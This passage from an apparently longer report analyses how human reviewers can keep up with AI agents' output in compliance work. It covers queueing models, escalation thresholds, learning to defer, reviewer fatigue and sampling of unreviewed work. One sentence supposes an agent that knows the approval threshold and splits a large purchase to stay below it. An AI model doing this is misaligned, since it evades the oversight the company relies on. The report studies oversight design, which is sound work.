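| 0.95 | 95% | 76% | 11.9 hours | 10.7 hours |

At both arrival rates, AI makes E[T²] 4.3 times as large, which lengthens the wait, but it also gives the reviewer more spare capacity, which shortens it. At 0.5 tasks an hour, spare capacity grows only from 50% to 60% of the reviewer's time, a factor of 1.2. This is too little to make up for the delays when one failed file holds up all the others, so the wait gets much longer. At 0.95 tasks an hour, spare capacity grows from 5% to 24%, a factor of 4.8, which slightly outweighs the larger E[T²], so the wait gets slightly shorter.

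Bartolucci and Vivo turn this comparison into a general condition. Let t be the average time per task and v its variance divided by t². The subscript m stands for manual work and the subscript a for AI-assisted work. AI shortens the average wait if and only if

**(1 + vₐ) / (1 + vₘ) < (tₘ / tₐ)² × (1 − ρₐ) / (1 − ρₘ)**

The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become, and the right side measures how much unpredictability the time savings can offset. In the example, the left side is about 6.7, while the right side rises from 1.9 at 0.5 tasks an hour to 7.5 at 0.95. The two sides are equal at about 0.94 tasks an hour, so AI shortens the queue only for a reviewer who was already close to overload.

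The ten-hour rework makes this an extreme case. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own illustration, drafts need half an hour of review, and 15% return for rework that averages a little over two hours. Under those assumptions, AI starts to shorten the wait at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Neither set of numbers comes from a real workplace, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

The result also depends on the formula's assumption that a review and its later rework are one unbroken job, during which all other drafts wait. If the reviewer in the example could interrupt rework whenever a new draft arrived, new drafts would wait less than two minutes on average at 0.5 tasks an hour. The rework would take longer to finish, but that would be acceptable for many supplier files. A company can therefore avoid much of the harm by giving rework its own time or staff, provided that the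 rework is less urgent than new files, which it won't be after a data breach.

For an overloaded team, the first concern is the average workload. Suppose 1.1 tasks an hour reach a reviewer who needs one hour to do each by hand. Under the same model, at least 46% of the tasks must go through the AI route to stop the backlog from growing. At 1.25 tasks an hour, sending every task through the AI route isn't enough, because at 0.8 hours each they take up all of the reviewer's time.

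Bartolucci and Vivo also find that, if all tasks are alike, the wait is always shortest when a company uses AI either for all of them or, if the manual team can keep up, for none. They drop this conclusion when some tasks suit AI better than others, as with supplier files. For example, a reassessment of an office-furniture supplier will rarely lead to ten hours of rework, while the first assessment of a payroll provider could.

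### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simpler formula for a related problem. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot works on its own and how much attention it then needs. In the version in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023),

**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

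Neglect time is how long a person can ignore the machine before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it. If an agent works alone on a supplier file for 150 minutes and the result takes 30 minutes to review, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can handle, is 180/30 = 6.

One person tends to be able to handle around ten machines that need frequent but brief attention. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's experiments with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026) used pilot tests to choose the size of a drone fleet. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions were take-offs that took five seconds, and the rest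 took 38 or 51 seconds. These figures imply nine to twelve drones per person.

The basic formula has an obvious flaw. Six agents that each need 30 minutes of review every three hours occupy the reviewer 100% of the time. That works only if they finish exactly half an hour apart. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, therefore included the time that a machine spends waiting for its operator. With that correction, the formula becomes

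**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time to regain awareness) + 1**

The last item in the brackets is the delay caused by the operator losing track of the situation. If finished files wait 30 minutes in the queue and another 15 while the reviewer refamiliarizes themselves with the case, the fan-out in the example drops from six to three.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and loss of awareness was the main cause. Under management by exception, in which the system runs by itself and the operator steps in only when necessary, predicted capacity still dropped by 36%. Companies that review only exceptions will probably see a similar effect, since a reviewer who sees one file in twenty has to learn the background of each from scratch. Verifying an exception is therefore likely to take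 longer than the average verification did when people reviewed everything.

Unlike a drone, which hovers or crashes when it needs help, an agent can leave its finished draft in the queue and start another file. Too many agents per reviewer therefore lead to a backlog of drafts rather than idle agents.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) sets a similar limit on agents that need supervision. In its simulation of software teams, monitoring agents must take fewer hours than people have left after communicating with one another. If each person has 35 such hours a week and each agent needs five hours of monitoring, the limit is just under seven agents per person. Herbold treats this limit as necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes complete documentation, which makes agents quicker to monitor. Early in a project, while much of the documentation is missing, monitoring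 can take more hours than people have.

Herbold's model also includes a feedback loop that Erlang C excludes. When agents' requests for help go unanswered, the team's coordination gets worse. The agents then work more slowly, make more mistakes and ask for help more often, which lengthens the queue. Something similar could happen in vendor-risk work if agents keep drafting new findings based on unchecked earlier ones.

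### Comparing ways to shorten the queue

The formulas can be used to compare remedies for the team of four reviewers that gets 7.6 files an hour. The first three changes below each reduce utilization from 95% to 76%, while the last leaves it at 95%.

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 134 minutes |
| A fifth reviewer | 12 minutes |
| 20% fewer files | 16 minutes |
| Reviews 20% shorter | 13 minutes |
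| Every review takes exactly 30 minutes | about 67 minutes |

For a team this close to its limit, almost any reduction in utilization brings large gains, so the choice of method should depend mainly on cost and side effects.

Hiring a fifth reviewer has the fewest side effects, but it costs a salary and only postpones overload if the agents' output keeps growing. Naito shows that one-time reductions in load also only postpone overload. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, even a permanent cut of 95% delays overload by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate instead nearly doubles the time left before overload, however long that is.

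Reducing the number of files is cheaper, but its safety depends on which files no longer reach a reviewer. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it attempts fewer actions that require approval, and thinks an overloaded team would gain more from halving escalations this way than from hiring. The example supports this, since halving arrivals cuts the average wait to about two minutes, well below the wait with a fifth reviewer. However, an agent that knows the approval threshold might split a large purchase into several that fall below it, so a company that uses this method should check whether the missing escalations were unnecessary.

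Shortening reviews is the most dangerous option, because escaped errors can cost more time than it saves. Suppose that in the example with ten hours of rework, 20% of unreviewed drafts would return and review can't bring this below 2%. Add that 18 minutes of review leaves 5%, as before. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for p(r) then gives these results:

| Review time | Drafts that return | Average human time per task |
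|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 9.3% | 1.08 hours |
| 18 minutes | 5% | 0.80 hours |
| 27 minutes | 3.2% | 0.77 hours |

Halving the review time makes using AI slower than doing the work by hand, while reviewing for longer reduces the total workload. The best way to shorten reviews is therefore to remove tasks that don't help catch errors, such as searching for a document or reformatting a finding.

Making review times more regular can shorten a queue even when the amount of work stays the same. For a single reviewer, replacing exponentially distributed review times with identical ones exactly halves the wait, and the effect is nearly the same for a team of four. A company cannot make all supplier files alike, but it can prevent the longest reviews by returning incomplete files to the agent or the supplier before a reviewer opens them.

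The timing of arrivals also affects the wait. If agents work overnight and deliver 48 files at nine in the morning, the average file waits more than two and a half hours during the day. When files arrived throughout the day, the wait was 15 minutes at the same 75% utilization. Delivering the files in smaller batches shortens the wait only if the agents also do the work later; otherwise, finished files just wait before delivery instead of after it. Doing the work later also means that the evidence is more recent when the reviewer reads it.

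### Limits on agent output and refusal at the deadline

All these changes can fail if the agents' output grows again. A cap guards against this, but its effect depends on what it limits.

Naito proposes capping the team's total review hours, for example at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. This keeps reviewers from having to rush, because a file counts as finished only after a review of the required depth. But if incoming work exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows without limit, and by Little's law so does the delay. Naito still considers this an improvement, because people can see a growing queue and argue about it, but they can't see a decline in review quality.

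To limit the backlog as well, the company has to limit what enters the queue. It might program its agents to stop drafting when eight files are waiting. With ten requests an hour and the same four reviewers, the reviewers would finish about 7.8 files an hour, and a file would wait 39 minutes on average. The agents would leave about 22% of requests untouched. If the work is optional, such as an extra check on a low-tier supplier, the company can drop those requests. Required requests still have to wait, but they wait before the agent starts on them, so they have used no computing time, their evidence isn't going out of date, and a manager can still decide which to handle first.

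Besanson's SARC framework handles overload with a deadline. Each action that needs approval has a reversibility window, the time during which the company could still undo the action without growing costs. If no reviewer has decided by the end of the window, the software refuses the action. Letting it through instead would remove the safeguard when reviewers were busiest. In Besanson's example, the software holds a purchase order of at least €50,000 for up to 600 seconds while a manager approves, rejects or changes it. If the manager changes the order, the software checks it against the rules again before carrying it out.

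Besanson uses Erlang C to check whether a team can meet such a deadline. If 12 orders an hour need approval and each takes an average of four minutes, one manager would be busy 80% of the time, and 49% of the orders would wait more than ten minutes. With two managers, about 1% would. The true share of refusals would differ somewhat, because refused orders leave the queue and the time spent on the decision also counts toward the deadline. Supplier files that take 30 minutes to check would need a much longer deadline.

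If the team can't meet the deadline, Besanson recommends hiring more people, blocking that type of action or using a stricter rule that escalates cases earlier. Earlier escalation gives reviewers more time for each case, but the stricter rule may not help because, as Besanson points out, it also sends them more cases, which lengthens the queue.

Refusing an agent's proposal is a safe default when doing nothing is safe. A supplier can usually wait another day for approval, although employees will buy services without asking if the company refuses too often. Refusing a proposal to dismiss a money-laundering alert may not solve anything, because the alert stays open and still needs an investigator, and the bank's deadline for reporting suspicious activity may keep running. Refusing a proposal to suspend a supplier after a breach likewise leaves the company's data at risk.

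### What the models leave out

Erlang C does not account for the quality of a review. A reviewer who approves every file after ten seconds would appear to perform well, with almost no utilization and no backlog. Companies that judge their review process by waiting times alone therefore reward reviewers for approving files without properly examining them.

The formula also assumes that people work at the same speed whether two files are waiting or two hundred. In practice they tire, and they may check less as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo find that checking less would be rational for a reviewer who weighs the harm of delay. A real team could therefore have a shorter backlog than the formula predicts but miss many more errors. Backlog records and experiments with reviewers are better evidence than the formula of how reviewers respond to a growing queue.

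Several other assumptions make the predicted waits too short. One new regulation or one breach at a widely used cloud provider can trigger hundreds of reviews at once, so arrivals are often less independent than the formulas require. Reviewers also differ in what they can check. If only one member of a team of four is a data protection specialist, the reviews that need that specialist form a separate queue, with the long waits typical of a single reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo consider adding such differences between junior and senior staff to be one of the most important extensions of their model.

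The model accounts for quality only when errors come back to the same team. If a missed weakness leads to a data breach two years later, another department handles it, so the model leaves out that cost and makes the AI route look cheaper than it was. The model also assigns no cost to errors that nobody discovers.

Companies can measure most of the model's inputs by recording how long people spend on each file and linking any later corrections to it. The variance is the hardest to estimate because it depends on rare events. If 5% of files come back for rework, a pilot with 200 files will produce about ten such cases, and one unusually bad case could change the result.

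## Choosing which outputs a person sees

A company that wants to send fewer outputs to reviewers usually chooses which ones to send by risk score. Software estimates the probability that each finding is wrong, and a reviewer sees every finding above a threshold.

If the threshold is too high, wrong findings take effect without review (missed errors). If it is too low, reviewers spend time on findings that were already correct (needless escalations). Unless the score separates right findings from wrong ones perfectly, moving the threshold to reduce one problem increases the other.

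### Setting a threshold from costs

Reviewing a finding is worthwhile if the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the cost of the review. The expected cost of leaving it alone is the probability of an error, p, multiplied by the cost of a missed error. This gives the rule

**escalate if p > cost of a review / cost of a missed error**

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, if the probabilities are accurate, no other threshold has a lower expected cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, also uses a threshold based on these two costs. It calculates the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay.

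Suppose agents draft 1,000 findings about suppliers in a month. A review takes 20 minutes of a reviewer who costs €60 an hour, so it costs €20. Putting right a missed error costs €200 on average. The threshold is therefore 20/200, or 10%. Suppose also that the scores fall into five groups and are accurate:

| Estimated probability of error | Findings | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 |
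| 5% | 200 | 10 |
| 15% | 100 | 15 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 |

With a threshold of 10%, reviewers see the last three groups, which is 200 findings and about 67 hours of work. If they catch every error they see, the possible thresholds compare as follows:

| Findings escalated | Needless escalations | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73 | €14,600 |
| 100 (scores of 30% and above) | 58 | 31 | €8,200 |
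| 200 (scores of 15% and above) | 143 | 16 | €7,200 |
| 400 (scores of 5% and above) | 333 | 6 | €9,200 |
| All 1,000 | 927 | 0 | €20,000 |

At the setting that costs the company least, more than 70% of escalations are unnecessary. A manager who saw only that figure might raise the threshold and make the company worse off.

The cost of a wrong finding can differ greatly from the €200 average. If a wrong finding about the payroll provider's backups could cost €20,000, its threshold is 0.1%, and a reviewer should see it even if its score is in the lowest group. A missing certificate from an office-furniture supplier might cost €50, which puts the threshold at 40%. A company therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of finding. If the thresholds depend on the supplier's tier, a reviewer still has to check the tier separately.

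The threshold rises if reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors provides half the benefit for the same €20, so the threshold doubles to 20% and the findings that score 15% are no longer worth reviewing. Improving the reviews may then be better than cutting them.

Some teams set a threshold without using the cost of a missed error. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) trained a model on synthetic transactions and set its threshold so that about 90% of its alerts would be correct. They then tested it on 1.43 million later transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. The table compares that threshold with two looser ones and with a set of simple rules based on amounts and borders. The review hours in the table are based on their assumption of 20 minutes per alert.

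| Method | Alerts | Laundering caught | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 24 |
| Model, top 1% of scores | about 14,300 | about 236 | about 4,750 |
| Model, top 5% of scores | about 71,300 | about 580 | about 23,800 |
| Simple rules | about 152,500 | 525 | about 50,800 |

The strict threshold wastes almost no investigator time, but it misses 1,633 laundering cases (96%). Under the cost rule, it would make sense only if missing a case cost little more than a 20-minute investigation. The model still improves on the simple rules, since its top 5% contains more laundering in fewer than half as many alerts.

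### Whether the score is accurate

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate, so that about 5% of the findings with a score of 5% are wrong. If the true error rates in the two lowest groups in the supplier example are 3% and 15%, three times the scores, missed errors rise from 16 to 48. The reviewers can't notice this because they never see the findings in those groups.

The scores in this case still rank the findings in roughly the right order. That would be good enough for a team that always reviews the 200 riskiest findings, but a team that uses the cost rule would skip 200 findings it should review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a consistent bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

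A company could let the agent decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight language models, which predicted recorded human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, toxic comments and films. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. To measure each model's caution, the researchers told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that type of case. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half when it was about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how cautious it would be.

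They also estimated how accurate each model believed it was without such information. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were far too low for some loan applications and far too high for some comments.

Instructions helped some models. When a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option 65% of the time. Telling it the cost ratio and letting it reason for longer raised that to 87%. The small model Qwen3.5-9B reached nearly 100% after training on worked examples of the cost calculation, even on a type of decision left out of the training. But when the accuracy figure was removed from the prompt, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had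 learned to do the calculation but not to detect its own errors. All eight models are weaker than today's best, so newer models would probably score differently, but a company still has to measure the behavior of the model it uses.

Another approach is to estimate a model's uncertainty with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests this on financial questions, assuming reviewers can check 10 to 30% of the answers. For models that tend to commit to an answer too readily, the probe's score caught more errors than any score based on the output. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs already gave useful signs of uncertainty, the probe did no better than a combination of those signs. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company usually lacks if it rents a model over the internet.

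The reason for the uncertainty matters too. *LLM Performance Predictors* separates cases that lack evidence from cases that the policy doesn't cover. In vendor-risk work, an agent could respond to a lack of evidence by asking the supplier for the missing document. Only a case that the policy doesn't cover needs a reviewer's judgment right away.

### Ranking outputs when the number of reviews is fixed

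Many teams can check a fixed number of outputs and want to know which ones to check first. Starting with the outputs most likely to be wrong seems obvious, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that it can waste reviews on errors that the reviewer can't fix. They propose ranking outputs by

**review value = probability of error × ease of correction × impact / review cost**

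They tested the formula on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum possible. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. After those corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained with the risk ranking and 72% with the value ranking.

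A company should be careful about copying the value ranking. In a breakdown by type of error, it selected nearly all the wrong numbers for review but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. In a supplier file, such overstatements include treating a SOC 2 report on security as also covering availability, which a reviewer should catch. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the value ranking did worse than the risk ranking. Their main measure also gives no credit for rejecting an answer that the reviewer can't correct. A vendor-risk reviewer can reject a finding and ask for more evidence, so ease of correction should probably count for less in that work.

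### Learning to defer

A risk score of this kind estimates only how likely the agent is to be wrong. If a question is as hard for the reviewer as for the agent, escalating it takes up the reviewer's time without improving the answer. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right, and hands over a case only when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the agent.

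The idea grew out of C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues extended it to account for the person's errors. Two years later, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a practical training objective that leads to the best possible rule given enough data.

The system has two parts, a classifier that answers cases and a rejector that decides who should answer. During training, the system incurs a loss of 1 if it keeps a case and the classifier is wrong, or if it hands the case over and the person is wrong. Otherwise the loss is 0. The rule that minimizes the average loss is

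**hand over the case if P(person is right) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right)**

Suppose the classifier estimates a 70% probability that a supplier's recovery plan is adequate. The system sends the case to a specialist if one is available who gets 90% of such cases right. If the only person available is a generalist who gets 65% right, the system decides the case itself, even though a 30% risk of error is far above the threshold in the supplier example. The company then needs better evidence or a specialist.

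In this basic form, the method treats all errors as equally bad and people's time as free and unlimited. It also assumes the person answers the case alone. A reviewer who sees the agent's draft first may accept it out of automation bias, so their accuracy on unaided cases could be a poor guide to their accuracy when reviewing drafts.

#### Limited capacity

If one analyst were better than the classifier and all colleagues on every case, the basic rule would send that analyst everything. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this with a system called DeCCaF. Most of them work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. DeCCaF works in three steps:

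1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates, for each analyst, the probability that this analyst would decide the case correctly.
3. An optimization program assigns a whole batch of cases at once, for example a day's alerts, so that as many decisions as possible are likely to be correct and nobody gets more cases than they can handle.

Training the first two models gives more weight to more serious errors. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all a company has. Earlier methods for teams generally needed every analyst's decision on every training case.

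Alves and colleagues used one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymized real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. The analysts' chance of error depended on the details of each application. The six scenarios combined two alert volumes with three relative weightings of false positives and false negatives.

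In one scenario, accepting a fraudulent application counted about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. With a missed fraud counted as 1, the weighted errors per 100 alerts came to 4.58 when the classifier decided alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an older learning-to-defer method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in weighted errors across the six scenarios. DeCCaF clearly beat the older method in five of them and was no better than random assignment in the other.

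These gains come from matching cases to people, not from reducing the number of reviews. In the experiment, each analyst received roughly a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier, whichever method assigned them. A vendor-risk program with one or two employees has few people to match cases to, so the method suits large fraud and anti-money-laundering teams better.

If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their error rate rises and may look worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data.

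#### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF limits how many cases a person gets but assumes the person's accuracy stays the same up to that limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that drops that assumption. In the paper's simulation, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Each case the person handles moves them one step along the curve, while cases the AI handles don't tire them.

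Each case handed to the person makes them slightly less accurate on later ones. The system therefore has to plan ahead, and may handle a moderately hard case itself to keep the person fresh for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its choices. They rewarded correct answers and applied a penalty that grew whenever the person's share of the cases left a set range.

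They tested FALCON on four collections of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and photographs labeled by emotion. The system handled them in sequences of 100 or 200. Their measure is roughly the average accuracy over every possible division of work between person and AI. FALCON beat the best of four older methods on all four collections, by between 0.9 and 3 points. On the everyday objects, they also varied how quickly the person tired and trained each method on that pattern:

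| Simulated fatigue | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 |

Tracking fatigue makes little difference if people barely tire, but is worth several points if they tire quickly. Experiments on people are needed to find out how quickly real reviewers tire. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the person making the decisions was still simulated. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and gives the person no breaks within a sequence. Neither assumption fits supplier files, which can take five minutes or a day.

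The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) adjusts how much it hands over to a person based on whether that person's recent decisions were correct. It doesn't assume a fatigue curve, so it also covers people who recover after lunch or get worse for some other reason. On images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than a standard method that ignores time, though the experts in these tests were simulated too.

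The difficulty in compliance work is knowing whether recent decisions were correct. Mou and colleagues point out that the system gets this feedback only on cases it handed to a person, and only if someone later verifies them. For a supplier file, the company may not find out for a year, or ever. It could instead mix in some files with known errors and use the results on those, but this would create more review work.

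### Thresholds that change with the backlog

The cost rule treats a review as having a fixed price of €20. In a busy team, each additional file also delays the files behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, combine the risk threshold with a queueing model to include this delay. In their model, the best policy is to

**escalate if expected cost of no review ≥ cost of a review + cost of the added delay**

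They call the last term the shadow price of capacity. It rises with the number of files already waiting, so the best threshold rises too. In the supplier example, the threshold is 10% when nobody is waiting. If the backlog grows until one more file causes €20 of delay, the threshold becomes 40/200, or 20%, and reviewers stop seeing the findings that score 15%.

This rule makes economic sense, but it conflicts with the instruction to US bank examiners that banks should not set alert volumes solely to fit staffing. A bank would have trouble defending a practice of dismissing more alerts without investigation whenever its investigators were busy. The rule is easier to justify for routine findings about low-tier suppliers, where a company is free to choose how much to check.

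The agent's reliability can also change. A new model version or a new format for audit reports may cause more errors among findings with the same score. Wang and Rachev call this drift, and it affects the threshold in two opposite ways. Leaving a finding unreviewed becomes riskier, which is a reason to escalate more. But if the problem lasts, many more escalations will follow, which is a reason to save review time for later. Wang and Rachev prove that if the first effect is at least as large as the second, the best threshold falls when reliability drops. They expect this to be typical where an error is far worse than a delay.

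A team can reduce review only so far. If a company decides that some outputs are too risky to leave unreviewed, however long the queue, those outputs set a minimum workload. Wang and Rachev prove that if the long-run average of this minimum exceeds the reviewers' capacity, no policy can both meet the company's requirement and keep the queue from growing forever.

Suppose agents produce 20 files an hour and a team of four reviewers can check eight an hour. In normal times the company must review 30% of the files, or six an hour. When the agents are unreliable it must review 60%, or 12 an hour. If they are unreliable a fifth of the time, the average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 files an hour, which the team can just manage. The queue grows by four files an hour during each bad period and shrinks by two an hour afterwards. If the agents are unreliable two-fifths of the time, the average is 8.4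 files an hour, which is more than the team can check, and adjusting the threshold can't help. The company then has to hire reviewers, slow the agents down or improve them.

Wang and Rachev also simulated a content-moderation team that couldn't review everything. They compared their policy with a fixed threshold and with one that responded to the queue but not to drift:

| Policy | Average cost | Average tasks in the queue or under review | Severe errors |
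|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 0.2 | 40.9% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.0 | 5.8 | 4.7% |
| Responds to the queue and drift | 26.1 | 6.1 | 2.5% |

The 55% saving over the fixed threshold probably overstates the benefit, because the five reviewers had an average of 0.2 tasks in the system and were busy about 4% of the time. A lower fixed threshold would have made much more use of them. The last two rows give a more informative comparison, in which responding to drift cut severe errors almost in half but reduced the total cost by less than 4%.

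The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and never tire, which favors escalation. Wang and Rachev name fatigue as a subject for future work.

### When escalating more lets more errors through

If reviewers do tire, a low threshold can make them miss more dangerous outputs by giving them too many to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The last two groups, 83 actions, counted as dangerous. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a simulated reviewer saw those above a threshold.

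In the main setting, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A dangerous action can therefore get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if all are escalated |
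|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With capacity for 25 reviews, escalating 64% of the actions let about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let about 47 through. In the second case, roughly the last 60 actions went to a reviewer who caught only one dangerous action in five.

This result depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If people tired more slowly, or took breaks, escalating everything might be the safest choice. The labels are also uncertain, because Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. To estimate how much reviewers would disagree, Turan used three AI personas in place of human labelers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and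 0 is the level expected by chance). The personas' majority view matched Turan's labels 74% of the time. Real reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

Even the best setting sent 80 actions to a reviewer with capacity for 25. Sending fewer wasn't possible because the risk scores were too inaccurate, and catching every dangerous action meant escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Turan's simulation leaves out the option of holding actions until a rested reviewer is available. Holding them would prevent many of the errors but add a delay, which is usually acceptable for a supplier file. High review volume is also a security concern, because attackers can exploit an overloaded reviewer.

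### Sampling the outputs nobody reviewed

Every threshold leaves some outputs unreviewed, and the company needs to know how many of them are wrong. The simplest way to find out is to check a random sample. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the probability that n random outputs contain no error is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1% of outputs contain errors, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 299 is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A company that finds no errors in a sample of about 300 can therefore put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error, which take about 1,000 hours to check at 20 minutes each. As a rule of thumb, the limit after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the sample size.

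If the sample of 299 contains one error, the company can only say that the error rate is below about 1.6%. A plan that allows for one error and still supports the 1% limit needs 473 cases. The company must choose the plan in advance, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes the people checking the sample recognize every error. If they catch only 70%, finding no errors in a sample of 299 supports a limit of about 1.4%, and the 1% limit requires about 427 cases. These checks should therefore get more time than ordinary reviews, and the checker should ideally not see the agent's risk score.

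The sample has to include outputs with low scores, since no reviewer sees those otherwise. In the supplier example, 800 findings go unreviewed. If the scores are accurate, 16 of them are wrong, and a random sample of 100 will contain about two errors. If the true error rates are three times the scores, 48 are wrong, and the sample will contain about six. Finding six errors instead of two would alert the company to a problem it could not find by reviewing the 200 escalated findings. The company could also use the sample to recalibrate the scores and to notice when the agents become less reliable.

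Sampling only the outputs that look important can fail in the same way. In the money-laundering test, the strict threshold missed 1,633 cases. Only 51 of them involved amounts of 50,000 or more, while 1,034 involved amounts between 1,000 and 10,000. An auditor who checked only large transactions could not have found most of the missed cases.

A company can check more of the outputs near the threshold, where it expects more errors, as long as it also samples the rest and corrects for the different sampling rates. Suppose it checks 100 of the 200 findings that score 5% and 100 of the 600 that score 1%, and finds five errors in the first group and one in the second. It checked half of the first group and a sixth of the second, so each error counts as two in the first group and six in the second. The estimate is therefore 16 errors among the 800 findings, or 2%. Without the correction, the estimate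 would be 3%, based on six errors in 200 checks.

Random samples are much less useful when errors are rare. About 0.11% of the transactions that Nahimana and Gaba's strict threshold did not flag were laundering. A random sample of 299 of those transactions would contain no laundering 71% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would contain at least one case 97% of the time. Reviewers could use it to measure how much laundering the threshold misses, but they would typically find only three or four cases and leave more than 1,600 undiscovered.

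Random sampling is likely to miss errors that are rare, even when they are severe. Suppose 50,000 unreviewed outputs include five that would each send payroll data to a fraudulent supplier. A random sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including even one of them. Such outputs need a rule based on what they do, such as one that requires a reviewer's approval for every transfer of payroll data to a new recipient, even when the agent's risk score is close to zero.

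## Experiments on people checking many cases

In the simulations, the researchers chose how quickly reviewers tired. Studies of inspectors, examiners and screeners better show whether real people still find errors when they have a lot to check. The most relevant studies cover people who check others' work for a living.

### Long days, less time and busy seasons

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analyzed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and two US counties. They compared how many violations the same inspector recorded at the same establishment on different visits. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection of the day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection seemed likely to run past their usual finishing time.

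At that rate, an inspector's fifth visit of the day would turn up about 12% fewer violations than the first. Inspectors need evidence to cite a violation, so Ibanez and Toffel treat the shortfall as missed violations. Inspectors leaving cleaner places until later does not seem to explain the drop, because the places they visited later had, if anything, slightly worse records. The finishing-time effect is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when the analysis controlled for the hour of the day.

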